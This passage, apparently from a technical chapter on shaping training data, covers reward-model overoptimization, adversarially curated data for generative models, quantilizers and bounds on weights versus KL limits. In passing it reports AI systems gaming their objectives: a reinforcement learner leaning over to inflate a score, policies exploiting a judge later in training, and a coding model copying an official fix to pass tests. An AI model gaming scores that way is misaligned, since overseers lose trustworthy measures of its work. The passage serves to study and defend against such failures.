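| Top 0.1% | 10% | 93% |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 30% |

The strictest filter gives data no more honest than the unfiltered recordings. If liars used the phrase more often than honest staff, the filtered data would be less honest.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as true quality plus an independent error. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If its tail is also heavy enough compared with that of true quality, the average quality of the examples above a threshold returns to the source average as the threshold rises. If very large errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising. The theorem concerns the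 limit of ever stricter filters, so it can't be used to predict when a filter on a real corpus would start to do harm.

A poor judge can also spoil a dataset without an extreme threshold, as Anthropic's preference model did in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments.

### When someone manipulates the selection

Users may also choose bad samples on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend Ferbach and colleagues' analysis of repeated curation to the case where a company pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. Let $\phi$ be the share of malicious users, $r$ the reward that reflects what genuine users want, and $\tilde r$ the reward that malicious users follow. When users choose among very many samples, one round of selection and retraining changes the average of $e^r$ by

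$$(1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb E[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb E[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

The first term comes from genuine users and is never negative. The second is negative if malicious users tend to pick what genuine users dislike, and it can outweigh the first.

Wei and Zhang tested this with an image generator trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The simulated users liked aeroplanes best, then cars, and so on through the ten classes. With the users' real choices, the generator produced more and more aeroplanes. The attackers then reversed 20% of the preference labels, chosen to do the most damage. The generator came to produce mainly the classes that users liked least, while its images still looked about as good as before. Reversing 20% of the labels at random did much less harm.

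Adding real photographs in every round moved the generator back towards the ordinary mix of classes, but not towards what users wanted. The generator only imitated selected images in this experiment, so errors in the selection were enough to misdirect it.

### What a limit on the weights guarantees

In the example with the phrase, keeping the top 1% of replies made the phrase 100 times more common. That is the largest increase this filter can cause, because every reply it keeps has a weight of 100. This limit gives data shaping a safeguard that works even if the developer doesn't know what the judge gets wrong.

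Let $c(y)\ge0$ be the harm that a response causes, and suppose that no response has a weight above $k$. Its expected harm under the target is then

$$\mathbb E_T[c]=\sum_y p_S(y)\,w(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;k\sum_y p_S(y)\,c(y)=k\,\mathbb E_S[c].$$

If one source reply in a million is harmful and $k=100$, at most one reply in 10,000 is harmful after reweighting. As before, the source must be able to produce every response in the target.

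Jessica Taylor proposed an agent with this guarantee, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as what people would normally do, by expected score and picks at random from the top share $q$. Its expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution if it picks from the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it picks from the top 1%. A model that perfectly imitates a dataset filtered to keep only the top share by score is a quantilizer.

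If each response can have a weight of at most $k$, giving that weight to the highest-scoring responses until their total probability reaches 1 achieves the highest possible expected score. For the three replies about security updates, $k=10$ gives a 90% chance of the correct date and a 10% chance of the date with a competitor. The expected score is 1.10, compared with 0.83 for the exponential weights, the largest of which was 25.9.

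Best-of-N has a similar limit, because choosing among $N$ samples can make a response at most $N$ times as likely. But these limits multiply over repeated rounds. Eight rounds of choosing among four samples can make a response up to 65,536 times as likely, so the probability of a harmful response could rise from one in a million to 6.6%. Limits on single tokens multiply too. If each token can become at most 10% more likely, a 100-token response can still become almost 14,000 times as likely.

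If the scores have a limited range, the optimal policy in reward training also has bounded weights, but a policy that hasn't reached the optimum may exceed the bound. With a fixed dataset, the developer sets the weights before training. In both cases, the bound applies to the target distribution, and a network that learns this distribution imperfectly may produce other harms.

### Why a KL limit protects less

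The KL divergence averages the log weights, so a policy can give a few responses huge weights and still have a small divergence. If a one-in-a-million response comes to make up 1% of replies and the others keep their proportions, the divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx0.08.$$

The response has become 10,000 times more common. The exponential weights for security updates had a divergence of 0.92 and a largest weight of 25.9, so they could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most 26 in a million. A different policy with the same divergence could raise it to almost 9%.

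Kwa and colleagues prove that if the judge's errors have heavy tails, a policy can reach any expected score with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the probability of a score above $x$ is $1/x^2$ under the reference policy, and that extreme scores are all errors. Moving a share $10/x$ of the probability to responses with scores above $x$ raises the expected score by about 10 or more. The divergence is 0.08 for $x=1{,}000$ and only 0.00015 for $x=1{,}000{,}000$. The average quality of the responses hardly changes, even though the expected score rises.

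With a normal distribution, very high scores are so rare that moving a given amount of probability to them adds more KL divergence as $x$ grows. Kwa and colleagues also show that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. The overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured therefore needs another explanation, such as errors that depend on the quality of the response.

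The scores of current reward models may not be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extremely high scores, and using the best text they found in 1% of replies would raise the expected score by only 0.026, at a divergence of about 13. Future reward models could behave differently, but a developer can rule out this particular failure by limiting the range of the scores.

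### What a low limit costs

A low limit $k$ on the weights also prevents large improvements, because raising a behaviour from a share $a$ of the source to a share $b$ of the target requires $k$ to be at least $b/a$.

| Honest replies in the source | $k$ needed for 90% honesty | Possible rate of a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 3 in a million |
| 10% | 9 | 9 in a million |
| 1% | 90 | 90 in a million |
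| 0.01% | 9,000 | 9,000 in a million |

The guarantee is therefore strong for warranty questions and weak for questions about refurbished phones. If staff write new replies about refurbished phones, the limit can stay low, but those replies become part of the source and may contain harms of their own.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers with plain imitation and reinforcement learning in three games. The quantilizers imitated only the human attempts with the highest scores. In one game, the true goal was to keep a robot hopping forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned forwards, and the reinforcement learner leaned over and fell. The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on the true goal in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they used the top 1% of attempts.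 In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on what the score leaves out. The bound on harm counts harms without subtracting benefits. Suppose half the recorded replies help customers and the other half harm them equally, in ways the judge doesn't score. The average effect is zero, but a filter that keeps half the replies might keep the harmful half. If the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad and the developer knows only their average, imitating all the data is the only strategy with any guarantee.

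### Common harms and harms that add up

The limit doesn't help if the harm is already common. If 2% of the recorded replies contain half-truths that the judge scores as candid, a limit of 3 lets that share rise to 6%, and a limit of 50 lets it rise to 100%. Filtering by score alone can't solve this, because the scores don't separate these half-truths from candid replies. The developer needs better judgments or a source with fewer half-truths.

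Some harms arise only when many actions combine. Suppose the assistant is an agent that must take six risky steps in a row to cause a serious failure. If each step independently has a 10% probability in the source, the probability of failure is one in a million. A limit of 3 on each step allows each probability to rise to 30%, which makes the failure 729 times more likely. The developer could apply the limit of 3 to the whole sequence instead, but then each step's probability could rise to only about 12% if all six rose equally.

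The same problem occurs across customers. A salesperson who pushes unnecessary insurance on one customer in ten is a nuisance, but a limit of 10 would allow the assistant to push it on every customer, which might get the retailer into legal trouble. The bound on individual replies doesn't account for harm that depends on how many customers receive the same advice.

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly, or when the usual actions in the base distribution tend to have extremely good or bad results. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but in repeated situations it assumes that the costs are independent, which they aren't in the insurance example.

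### What a developer can inspect

A developer who trains on a fixed dataset can read it before training. If 1% of the training examples have a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Sampling in proportion to the training weights is best. In the earlier example, the phrase appears in one recorded reply in 10,000, so the developer would have to read about 30,000 recorded replies to have the same chance of finding it. After a filter that keeps the top 0.1%, the phrase appears in a tenth of the replies, and reading 29 is enough. The developer can then correct the judge before any model learns from the replies.

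In reward training, the samples change as the policy changes. Developers can record and read them, but samples from step 100 may look harmless even if the policy starts exploiting the judge at step 1,000. A compromise is to generate samples in large batches, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online training. Developers can then check each batch before the model trains on it.

Reading responses catches a fault only if the reader can recognize it. Someone who doesn't know the terms of the warranty will miss the same half-truths as the judge. The final response also may not show how the model produced it. If a coding model copies the official fix from a project's history, the fix will pass both the tests and a reader's check because it is correct. The copying is visible only in the record of the model's actions.

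Manipulated selection is hard to spot because each selected example can look normal. Wei and Zhang designed their attack to keep the false preferences close to the genuine ones. They warn that removing unusual choices may also remove the real preferences of minorities. Hidden signals from a teacher model are another fault that readers can't see.

Reading the data also doesn't tell the developer how a network will generalize from them, as Li and colleagues' conversations about cheese showed.
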